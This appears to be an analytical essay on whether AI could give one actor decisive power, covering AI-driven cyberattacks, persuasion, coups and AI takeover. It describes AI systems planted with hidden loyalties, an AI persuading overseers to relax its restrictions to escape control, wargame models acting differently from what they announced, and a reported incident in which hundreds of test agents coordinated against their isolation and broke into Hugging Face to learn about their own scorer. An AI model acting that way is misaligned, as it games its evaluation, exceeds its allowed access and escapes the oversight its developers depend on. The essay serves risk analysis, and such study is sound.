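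Stealth matters more in an attack on a whole country than in a single break-in, because the attacker must get into many systems and keep its access secret until the strike. Suppose the leader needs access to 50 systems, and defenders have a 2% chance each month of discovering its access to any given system. If preparation takes six months, the leader should expect to lose access to five or six systems, and the chance that defenders discover nothing is about 0.2%. Investigators could also learn from a single discovery what to look for in the other 49 systems.

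AI's speed would help an attacker most by shortening the preparations. If the leader got into all 50 systems within a week of the strike, the chance of staying undetected would rise to about 79%, assuming that working faster did not make its AI more conspicuous. A team of human hackers could hardly break into 50 unfamiliar organisations in a week, but thousands of copies of a capable AI might. AISI put the cost of a full-length attempt at The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85, so 10,000 attempts would cost about $850,000.

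However, the copies would face power stations, railways, banks and military bases that run different equipment, some of it decades old, and a weakness in one product may be useless against another. Some systems have no outside connection, so even a very skilled hacker may be unable to reach them. Still, a flaw in widely used software could expose thousands of organisations at once, though a single update could protect them all after a defender found it.

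Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have an inherent advantage because they need only one overlooked weakness, while defenders have to fix every one. That is true of a single system, but an attacker trying to disable a country has to succeed almost everywhere, because the country can still govern and fight if enough of its systems keep working.

AI might still make attacks on unusual equipment far more common. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, as an attack of the kind that only states and highly skilled specialists can carry out today. If a leader could produce hundreds of such programs, each suited to a different target, the variety of a rival's equipment would protect it much less. No published test comes near that scale, but the trend in AISI's results gives no reason to think it is impossible.

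### What the victim could still do

An attacker can get into a system without knowing exactly what will happen when it interferes. The effect on a power grid depends on how much electricity people are using, how engineers have set the safety equipment and how quickly the staff react. The leader could practise on copies of the rival's equipment, but only if it knew what the rival had. It could not rehearse on the real grid without alerting the people who run it.

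Staff could also fall back on slower methods. Engineers can operate some equipment by hand, hospitals can keep records on paper, and a general can send orders by courier. These methods would not keep a modern economy running, but a government does not need one to order retaliation, and a few surviving radio links might be enough.

How long the damage lasted would depend on what the attack destroyed. Technicians could restore wiped computers from backups, unless the attacker had reached the backups too. Physical damage could last much longer. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a cyberattack could burn out a power grid's large transformers, which can take years to replace. Losing many at once could leave large areas without reliable power long after the software was secure again.

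The leader's AI could also keep attacking during the repairs and break into each system as it came back online. This may be the best argument that a country could not recover. But the leader would need continuing access, and the defenders would now be trying to shut it out. They would no longer have to keep everything connected for normal business, so they could cut links to the outside world, run essential services on separate networks and replace the equipment they trusted least.

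Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that victims may struggle to trace AI-assisted attacks, which could tempt a state to launch one if it believes it won't be identified. Anonymity might protect a saboteur, but it is of little use to a state that wants to dominate the world, because the demands it must make of its rivals would reveal that it was responsible.

### Nuclear command systems

A rival that lost its power grid could still respond with nuclear weapons if its nuclear command were intact. Disabling that command is probably much harder than disabling the grid. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American nuclear command network has more than 250 systems on the ground, in space, in the air and under the sea. An attacker would have to cut every route by which a valid order could reach enough weapons to retaliate, though this would not require disabling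 every system.

Other nuclear powers organise their forces differently, so a method that worked against one might fail against another. Some have also planned for losing contact with their leaders. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet system for passing launch authority down the chain of command if a nuclear strike cuts off the leadership. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. An attacker could not know whether these plans would work as described, or whether a cyberattack on the command system would trigger the launch it was meant to prevent.

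*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, takes the danger more seriously. It lists new AI methods for disrupting command and control among the threats that American researchers are studying. Its main concern is the slow pace of upgrades, since even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI found a fatal weakness in the current system, the United States might not be able to fix it in time. The paper recommends preparing many different ways to retaliate, so that no single breakthrough could defeat them all, though it notes that this could start an arms race.

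The same paper, from November 2025, reports no known AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. It adds that a country that had made one would try to keep it secret, so the lack of public evidence is only mildly reassuring. AI could also create new weaknesses if governments used it in early warning and other parts of nuclear command. An attacker might then be able to feed false information to the AI and so mislead the people it advises on whether to launch.

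Delaying a launch order by half an hour could help an attacker carry out a disarming strike, but would not replace one, because the weapons would still exist when communications returned. Interference could also backfire. The Modern War Institute's article warns that even a slight loss of confidence that nuclear weapons are always available for an authorised launch could be destabilising. A government that found an intruder in its command system could not easily tell whether the intruder was spying or preparing an attack, and might raise its alert level.

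### Defenders with the same AI

An AI system that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for a defender. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats AI's effect on the balance between attack and defence as an open question. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a prediction by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI will almost certainly make attacks more effective by 2027, while also giving defenders new tools.

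A simple calculation shows why better AI can help either side. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The defender searches first and fixes every flaw it finds, and each side's chance of finding a flaw is independent of the other's. The attacker can use only the flaws it finds among those the defender missed.

| Share of flaws the defender finds | Share of flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
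|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99% | 1 |
| 50% | 90% | 45 |
| 90% | 99% | 10 |

When both sides improve together, the attacker gains at first and then loses ground as the defender runs out of flaws to fix. A lead is most valuable between those two stages. If a system has 100 flaws, an attacker that finds 90% of them has 45 to choose from if the defender finds only half, but about 10 if the defender is nearly as good. Security could still fail at a very high level of skill, because one usable flaw may be enough to break into a system. If both sides find 99% of the flaws, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed.

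The calculation leaves out similarities between the two sides' AI. If both use similar models, they may overlook the same flaws, which would help the defender. But programmers keep adding code, and the 2025 edition of the safety report warns that AI coding assistants can introduce new weaknesses.

Finding a flaw is also easier than fixing it. In a competition held by DARPA, the US military research agency, an AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and fixed 61%, leaving 16% found but not fixed. A repair protects nobody until the owner installs it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that infrastructure operators sometimes leave software unrepaired for years or decades because they cannot interrupt the service, the supplier has gone out of business, or other equipment works only with the old version.

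*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes the related point that better defensive technology helps organisations that are slow to adopt it only if they invest in it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) draws on the scholar Rebecca Slayton's argument that the balance between attack and defence depends on the cost of creating and managing a capable organisation, which is higher for some actors than for others. A large bank can employ people to check and install thousands of AI-generated repairs, but a small water company may not have anyone to do it.

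AI could reduce that burden as well. AISI reported in July 2026 that its engineers had used several leading models to look for weaknesses in their own research platform, and every model found something worth fixing. Ordinary organisations do not need the world's best model to improve their security, but protecting themselves against a leader whose AI is better than anything they have is harder.

### How long a window might stay open

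Models that anyone can download give a rough idea of how soon others catch up. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best of them performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models had 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the leading closed model can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best downloadable model can.

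The lag can understate differences in particular skills. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 shortly before its planned open release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, only about three months after Mythos Preview first finished it. But the best American models finished it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. On a separate test of 41 known software flaws, those models achieved the most severe kind of attack on 20 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

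These figures cover public models, and a rival government might have better ones or steal them. The leader might also have stronger unreleased models. AISI presents the lag as time in which defenders with access to the best models can prepare. A leader planning an attack could use the same months to find weaknesses that its rival's defenders could not yet find.

Whether a few months would be enough depends on how quickly the rival repairs its systems. A rival that catches up after five months could fix its most frequently updated software within days, so the leader could exploit that software for about five months. An old power station might stay vulnerable for another decade. But anyone with good enough AI could then exploit its weaknesses, and the leader has old power stations too, so a rival that caught up could attack the leader in return. To prevent this, Mitre's "splendid" strike would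 have to disable the rival's hackers as well as its infrastructure, and those hackers could work from other countries.

Preparing such a strike would also make the leader less safe, because keeping a flaw in shared software available for an attack means leaving the leader's own users exposed to it. When OpenAI's model Astra found two unknown flaws in a test, the company instead began reporting them to the software's maintainers. It also plans to give more defenders access to the model's advanced cyber abilities. The repairs protect everyone who installs them, including people in rival countries. A government could order its companies to keep such discoveries secret, but the other side might find and use the same flaws first.

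A rival can also prepare without matching the leader's AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient so that an AI race is less likely to lead to conflict. A state could apply the same idea to its infrastructure by storing spare transformers, keeping backups offline and training staff to work without computers. These measures would help even against unforeseen attacks. But they cost money and take time, and a government that began only after falling behind might not finish before the leader could strike.

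## Could superior persuasion and strategy win without a war?

An actor that could get its rivals to submit without a war would not have to find their submarines or break into their command systems. AI might make this possible through persuasion, by convincing a rival's leaders or people to accept the actor's rule. It might also do so through planning, by making much better decisions than any opponent in diplomacy and crises, gradually leaving the opponent with no good options. Researchers have tested AI persuasion on thousands of people but AI planning mostly in games.

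### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which almost 7,000 people held about 19,000 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

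The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
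| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

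The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to the AI or to canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

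The effects of repeated conversations might add up, but the experiments did not test this. If each conversation caused a lasting shift of 1.9 points, ten would move a person 19 points. But later conversations could have less effect because the person would already have heard the best arguments, or more if the person came to trust the AI.

### From a donation to a government

Participants lost almost nothing by giving away 21 pence, whereas a government that submitted to a rival would lose its power and perhaps its members' lives. The political scientist Alex Weisiger argues that even a perfectly worded message could not persuade policymakers, soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025), an article for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, he adds that people who suspected enemy propaganda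 would probably resist harder. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive. But labelling it as coming from a country that demands the reader's surrender would do much more damage.

A government can also slow the conversation down. In the experiments, the AI's advantage came from making claims faster than a person could, to people who had no staff to check them. A cabinet can ask for the proposal in writing, give its advisers a week and have its own AI answer every claim. The participants heard only one side, so the experiments don't show how persuasive an AI would be if another AI argued back.

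Convincing one person would usually not be enough either. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. If surrender required the consent of ten officials, and the AI had an independent 48% chance of persuading each, its chance of persuading all ten would be less than one in a thousand. Real officials influence one another, so the first few converts might win over the rest, or the holdouts might change the converts' minds. A dictator could decide alone but would also have the most to lose.

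Slow influence on public opinion is more plausible than sudden surrender. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and the companies that build these chatbots can decide which positions they argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this control could give AI suppliers power even if everyone had equal access to the same models. A leader in AI whose chatbots were popular abroad might help friendly parties win elections there. But the next election could reverse the result, and China builds its own models.

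An AI system acting on its own behalf could begin with the people who oversee it. They would be easier targets than a hostile foreign government, because they may talk to it all day and rely on its advice. Persuading a few of them to relax its restrictions might help it escape control, but it would still need some way to gain power over everyone else.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, leave "decisive strategic advantage via super-persuasion" as an open research question. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes a race to superintelligence. They also list peaceful methods that rely less on clever arguments, such as demonstrating the leader's capabilities and credibly promising to share the benefits of AI and not to attack. A rival might reasonably accept such an offer, but mainly because of what the leader could give or threaten.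 Persuasion would then help the leader use an advantage it had gained by other means.

### AI models in a nuclear crisis

A leader with a superb planner might outmanoeuvre rivals without convincing anyone, by choosing the right threats, concessions and alliances. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash handle such choices by having them play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. They played 21 games, including one in which each model faced a copy of itself. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

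On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose its actual one. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Nine games had no deadline, although play stopped after 40 turns. Twelve had an earlier deadline that the models knew about.

The models could be cunning. Claude usually did what it had announced when little was at stake, which built trust. Once it was using nuclear threats or weapons, it went further than it had announced most of the time, and its opponents never adjusted. Claude won all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but only two of six with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of eight with one. The models' ranking depended on the type of crisis, so the results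 don't show a single strategic ability that wins everywhere.

The models were weak at forecasting. Payne placed the options on a numerical scale, with a major conventional operation at 80, nuclear signalling at 125 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Even Claude's average error was larger than the 45-point gap between a major conventional operation and nuclear signalling.

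The errors could decide a game. In one, with two turns left, Claude had almost won and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but predicted another empty threat anyway and lost.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. According to *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), experiments of this kind have produced alarming headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI. But the rules of these games encouraged escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to how much more extreme it was, and a large enough gain ended the game. The game counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. A side that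 launched alone would lose some of its forces but could still win, whereas in reality it would have to expect a devastating response.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game sometimes simulated accidents by replacing a player's move with a more extreme one. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises Payne for writing that GPT-5.2 had "proved willing" to go that far. It also points out that both of those GPT-5.2 games ended immediately, so neither side could react to learning that the escalation was an accident.

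Two results count against the idea that an actor could win through threats. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side backed down only 25% of the time, and no model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. Human leaders might behave differently. Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

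Contests between models can show how they reason, when they deceive and how a deadline changes their behaviour, which would matter to a government considering taking advice from one. The contests cannot show that an AI would outplay a human government, because no humans took part and one of the two models usually had to win. Even the differences between models are uncertain, because Claude and GPT-5.2 played each other only three times under each condition. Real governments are also not limited to 30 options, have allies and legislatures, and can take years to respond.

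### Why a brilliant plan can still fail

Weisiger argues that even a perfect strategist would often lose to a competent opponent, because people in a contest learn to be unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can cross a mountain range by one of two passes and the defender can hold only one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker finds the open pass half the time, however intelligent it is. An AI might guess correctly 70% of the time if it noticed habits in the defender's choices, but the defender could bring that back to 50% by tossing a coin instead.

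He uses the German conquest of France in 1940 to show that famous strategic successes were often gambles. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army. A better strategist might have identified the same plan as the best one available, but it would still have been a gamble.

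Some obstacles remain even when the planner knows everything. Defenders who spread out, hide and give up ground slowly are very hard to break through, because an attacker that masses its forces exposes them to concentrated fire. Weisiger accepts that AI might find the cheapest route through such defences, but says that "the cheapest route would still be far from free." Even if its plan worked perfectly, an attacker facing a nuclear power would also have to worry that the defender might use its nuclear weapons as it began to lose.

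The advantage of fast decisions is limited too, even if an AI could direct a swarm of drones faster than any human staff could respond. In Ukraine, both sides have used jamming and simple nets against drones, and any weapon that works well becomes the enemy's first target. The attacker has to keep replacing what it loses, so factory output eventually matters more than decision speed. Well-supplied defenders with advanced AI of their own might become even harder to attack.

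This argument is strongest when the two sides have similar equipment. Weisiger himself expects AI to widen the gap between advanced armies and those that have not prepared for it. His examples come from wars between human commanders, and no war has tested the much larger difference in ability that superintelligence would create. A superior mind might also find a new option, such as a third way across the mountains. It would then win through a new capability, perhaps one nobody can yet describe, and not just by choosing better among known options.

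### Where intelligence pays

AI has already beaten the best people at some kinds of strategy. Payne notes that it reached superhuman level in a version of the board game Diplomacy, a game of shifting alliances, that doesn't allow players to talk. But the rules of Diplomacy never change, and a program can play against itself any number of times.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, compares war with eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning, including plentiful data, clear goals with clear feedback, and a problem that does not change quickly. War rarely meets most of them. It comes closest on tolerance for error, since armies expect some mistakes, but nuclear operations are an exception.

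| Activity | Do the rules stay the same? | How soon is the result clear? | How many attempts are possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | Yes | Minutes or hours | Millions |
| Looking for software flaws | Until the next update | Often seconds or minutes | Thousands |
| Persuading people online | Mostly | Minutes, for the immediate effect | Thousands |
| Fighting a long war | No | Weeks or years | One, made up of many smaller decisions |
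| Managing a nuclear crisis | No | Hours or days | Perhaps one |

Intelligence helps most when a planner can try something with little effort or risk, see quickly whether it worked and try again under the same rules. It helps less when the outcome depends on chance or on facts the opponent is hiding, or when only a few moves are available. An AI that has read about every crisis in history still has very few examples of confrontations between nuclear powers, and none of them ended in a nuclear exchange.

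The article also explains why the computer scientist David Parnas resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's missile defence programme. The software would have had to work the first time and distinguish warheads from decoys whose features nobody could know before the battle. Engineers usually make military software reliable by correcting it in the field, but a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would have left no time for that.

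Some of the article's scepticism is out of date. It was written when ChatGPT was new, and it describes AI as a prediction machine that leaves judgement to people. Today's AI agents can pursue a goal for hours and draw on broad background knowledge. But better AI does not reveal an opponent's secrets or give a government a second attempt at handling a crisis.

### Small advantages over many decisions

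Governments make thousands of decisions about weapons, trade, alliances and intelligence, and an AI that was slightly better at each could gain a great deal overall without a single brilliant move. Suppose it has a 55% chance of beating its rival in each decision, all decisions matter equally, and none affects the others.

| Number of decisions | Chance that the AI wins most of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
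| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

Chance dominates a single decision but largely averages out over a thousand, which is how casinos make money. This is the best reply to the claim that chance limits the value of skill.

This produces a decisive strategic advantage only if the gains last and no single loss is fatal. If each of 100 bold moves against a nuclear rival carried a 1% risk of nuclear war, the chance of at least one war would be about 63%. A cautious planner could avoid such moves, but it would then give up the ones that threaten the rival's survival, which are the ones that could make it submit. Making a thousand decisions also takes time, during which the rival can improve its own AI, copy what works and find allies who are also worried about the leader.

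Experiments could show whether small advantages accumulate faster than opponents adapt. Researchers could run long wargames between human teams with equal resources, give one team an advanced AI adviser, and vary the number of decisions. They could also change the rules partway through and let the losing team study the record before playing again. If small advantages accumulate, the AI-assisted team should win more often in longer games. If Weisiger is right about counter-innovation, that team's advantage should shrink as the other team learns. Governments could also record an AI's forecasts of what their rivals will do over several years and compare them with experienced analysts' forecasts.

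Coaching the debaters was a small test of this kind, and the result favours the AI. After the coaching, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation but barely closed the gap with the AI. However, a rival government could use AI itself, which the debaters were not allowed to do.

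## Could AI workforces replace the people whose cooperation power requires?

Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed the right-wing politician Wolfgang Kapp as head of the German government. Senior civil servants ignored his instructions, a general strike brought the city to a halt, and he gave up after four days. The organisers of the Soviet coup of August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

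People can also leak a plan, do their jobs badly or change sides. If AI and robots that obeyed one person did the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, that person would need far less help from other people.

Suppose a plot needs 500 people, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing or informing on the others. The chance that all 500 cooperate is about 0.7%. If AI does the work of 480 of them, the chance that the other 20 all cooperate is about 82%. Real plotters choose people they trust and can survive a few refusals, so the first figure is too low. But a plot still becomes much easier when fewer people have to know about it.

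Copies of one AI system would probably mostly make the same choice when given the same order, so if the model was trained to reject illegal orders, its copies might all reject them. A ruler can dismiss reluctant officers and promote willing ones, but would have to retrain or replace a model that refused, and the engineers needed to do that might refuse too. An AI workforce could therefore be a stronger check on power than a human one, or no check at all, depending on whom it obeys.

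### Whom the AI obeys

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought, that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy.

A president or general could reduce his dependence on people's cooperation by replacing staff with AI that is openly loyal to him. This might look like ordinary modernisation, since every department would have its own reasons to want faster and cheaper work. The danger would become apparent only when the leader gave an unlawful order. A legislature could prepare for this by requiring government AI to obey the law above any individual, but it would have to act while it could still enforce the rule.

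The people who build the AI could instead give it a hidden loyalty to themselves. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the example of military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Until the coup, the officials who bought the robots would believe the machines served the state. If such an AI also did much of the work of developing its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them.

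A third possibility is that a few people at an AI company or in government have exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking. They could use it to gain power gradually, while their opponents had only weaker AI to advise them. AI companies already use models internally before anyone else can, although today's models are far from able to run a coup.

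Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse, check their models for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several institutions. They also want governments to supervise the developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Some of these measures conflict with what a country must do to stay ahead of its rivals. To keep discoveries from foreign spies, it has to tell fewer people about them, but the fewer people who know what the best AI can do, the easier it is for one of them to misuse it.

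Armed forces still consist overwhelmingly of people, and a country would need years to replace them. If a plotter acted when machines did only half the army's work, the human soldiers might fight back. But he would not have to replace everyone. Control of the capital, the communications network and a few loyal units has often been enough for a coup, and human soldiers elsewhere might accept the result to avoid a civil war.

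The plotter would also have to trust the AI. A ruler who suspects a general can ask other officers to watch him, but a ruler who has replaced his officers with AI would have to rely on one AI to watch another. If the systems turned out to have aims of their own, he would already have removed the people who could have stopped them.

### From one country to the rest

Many dictators have controlled their own countries without being able to control the world. Stalin had almost no domestic opposition left by 1945, but he could not dictate to the United States. In their account of an American national AI project, Barnett and Scher list maintaining a lead over other countries, converting it into a decisive advantage, and avoiding an authoritarian power grab as separate challenges. The project could lead to an authoritarian power grab whether or not it gained a decisive advantage over other countries.

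A coup would remove some restraints on attacking other countries. Winter-Levy thinks public opinion helped to restrain American leaders after 1945, and a dictator with an obedient AI army would have less reason to fear it. But the dictator would still have to worry about retaliation, because any enemy warheads that survived his first strike could destroy the cities, data centres and power stations his rule depended on.

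He could also forbid companies to export their most profitable technology, which Davidson expects would be hard for a democracy. That would help the country outgrow its rivals, though probably over years. Meanwhile, the coup could damage the country's lead. Researchers might leave, allied countries might stop supplying the machines that make advanced chips, and rivals who had tolerated an elected government's AI programme might attack a dictator's.

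An AI workforce would probably help most in occupying a rival that had already been defeated. A common rule of thumb for controlling a hostile population is 20 soldiers or police officers for every 1,000 inhabitants. By that standard, occupying China would take about 28 million people, more than 20 times as many as the American armed forces have on active duty. No country could recruit so many reliable people, but one with enough factories might instead build robots, which would keep working even if the war became unpopular. AI that monitored communications could reduce the number needed.

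An AI workforce would help an actor keep control over the long term, which most of the other routes leave unexplained. But it would have to include robots, because software can read people's messages but cannot arrest them. The actor would also first have to win by some other route, because an occupying army, human or robotic, cannot enter a country that can still destroy the occupier's cities.

### Depending on a foreign supplier's AI

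A leader might gain influence over other countries without invading them if their governments and armed forces came to depend on the leader's AI. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes five ways an AI supplier can affect what an army does without having authority over it, and measures that would help limit this influence.

| Source of influence | How it works | What reduces it |
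|---|---|---|
| Built-in restrictions | The model refuses some tasks, or the contract forbids them | The army sets its own limits in software it controls |
| Updates | A new version gives different advice or makes different mistakes | A right to keep the old version or return to it |
| Withdrawal | The supplier suspends access or raises the price | A replacement model and a way to work without either |
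| Missing records | Only the supplier can see why the model changed or refused an answer | The army keeps its own record of versions, requests and results |
| Habit | Staff adapt their plans to what the model does well | Buyers judge models partly by how easily they could replace them |

None of this requires the supplier to have bad intentions. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disagreed over the company's restrictions on using its models, especially for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. According to press reports that Wei and Shu cite, the department then treated Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic is an American company, so the government could press it through contracts, legislation and the courts. A government that bought its AI abroad would have much less power over the supplier, which might also have to follow its own government's orders.

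Wei and Shu recommend treating AI models as replaceable parts of a system that the state owns. The state's software would convert each model's output into a standard format, so that engineers could swap one model for another without rebuilding everything that depends on it. The software would also choose a model for each task, and people would have to approve any action with serious consequences. Wei and Shu present this as a public version of their own design and have not tested it, so nobody knows how well an army could switch models during a war.

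A replacement also has to be good enough. If downloadable models lagged as far behind on military tasks as AISI found on cyber tasks, a country that lost its foreign supplier might be set back by about half a year. That delay would be tolerable at today's pace of progress but much more serious if AI improved several times as fast. A country that wants a usable fallback therefore has to keep improving it.

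A country can protect itself against losing access to a foreign model or receiving unwanted updates by running the model on its own computers. The model could still have a hidden loyalty. An audit might find it, but auditors have no reliable way to prove that a large model has none. A cautious government could use foreign AI for translation and logistics but insist on domestic systems for weapons and military command, even if those performed worse.

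A supplier also tends to lose leverage over its customers once it uses their dependence as a threat. Russia cut off most of its pipeline gas to Europe in 2022, and prices soared. But European countries found other suppliers, and the European Union continued to support Ukraine. A government that cut off an ally's AI could expect its other customers to start looking for alternatives at once.

The leader could still gain a good deal from customers too small to build their own systems. If enough of them joined its economic bloc, the bloc might produce more than half of world output, the threshold for outgrowing everyone else. But China and Russia would remain outside it.

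### AI systems that need no human allies

An AI system could seek power for itself even if no person wanted to rule the world, and it would not have to win the loyalty of an army. A human plotter starts alone and has to recruit supporters who might betray the plot, while an AI with enough computing power could start with thousands of copies of itself. If the copies shared its aim, it would need no human supporters. Barnett and Scher consider loss of control the default outcome if superintelligence arrives soon, though many researchers disagree.

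The AI would need other kinds of help, because its copies run on chips in data centres that need electricity, cooling and repairs. Barnett and Scher point out that training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes today's projects fairly easy to detect and sabotage. New chips come from factories that depend on suppliers in many countries. An AI that killed or drove away the workers in these industries would soon lose its power supply and any chance of lasting control.

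Until robots can do the physical work that keeps an AI running, the AI needs people's cooperation just as a dictator does, though from different people. It could do without soldiers sooner than without electricians. But electricians are a weaker check on power, because a soldier usually knows whom he is being asked to shoot, while power station staff do not know what each customer does with the electricity. They could stop an AI only if they learned what it was doing and agreed to act. Even then, they might hesitate if hospitals, banks and food deliveries relied on the same data centres.

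A general-purpose robot workforce would therefore bring both dangers closer. A dictator could have robot police that could not mutiny, and an AI could have robots to maintain its machines. The date when robots can build and repair power stations, chip factories and more robots may matter more to this route than the date when AI first surpasses people at office work.

### What large groups of agents have done

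In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. The incident provided unusually direct evidence of how AI agents behave in large numbers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done, and reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk is Cotra's colleague at METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

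*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes about 1,200 AI agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week and formed large teams, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 took part in the attack. Cotra had expected to find a few agents that had each gone astray separately. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), the agents worked together toward goals that none could have achieved alone.

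Some agents also risked failing their own task so that the group could learn something useful, often after other agents had pressed them to do so. Cotra found that they were eager to help even when it did nothing for their own results. In this case, copies with separate tasks mostly worked together rather than against each other, and no person had organised them.

Their common purpose was narrow, however. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn more about the program that would score their test. All the agents faced the same test, so they had an obvious reason to cooperate, yet about 500 did not join the attack. The incident does not show that they would have stayed united for months, or agreed on who should get something that only some of them could have. They also depended on OpenAI's computers throughout.

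Cotra thinks the incident was "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is her personal opinion, and there is no established way to measure the distance. The agents coordinated and were willing to break rules, which are both important parts of a takeover. But they did not have to build anything, keep a power station running or hold out against people determined to stop them.

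The incident should also worry anyone who hopes to rule through AI, because the agents disregarded limits their own developer had set, and a dictator needs an army that does what he says. Better training might make AI more obedient, which would reduce the danger of a takeover by AI but not the danger of a coup by whoever gives the orders. Guarding against both would require AI that obeys legitimate instructions and refuses to help anyone seize power.

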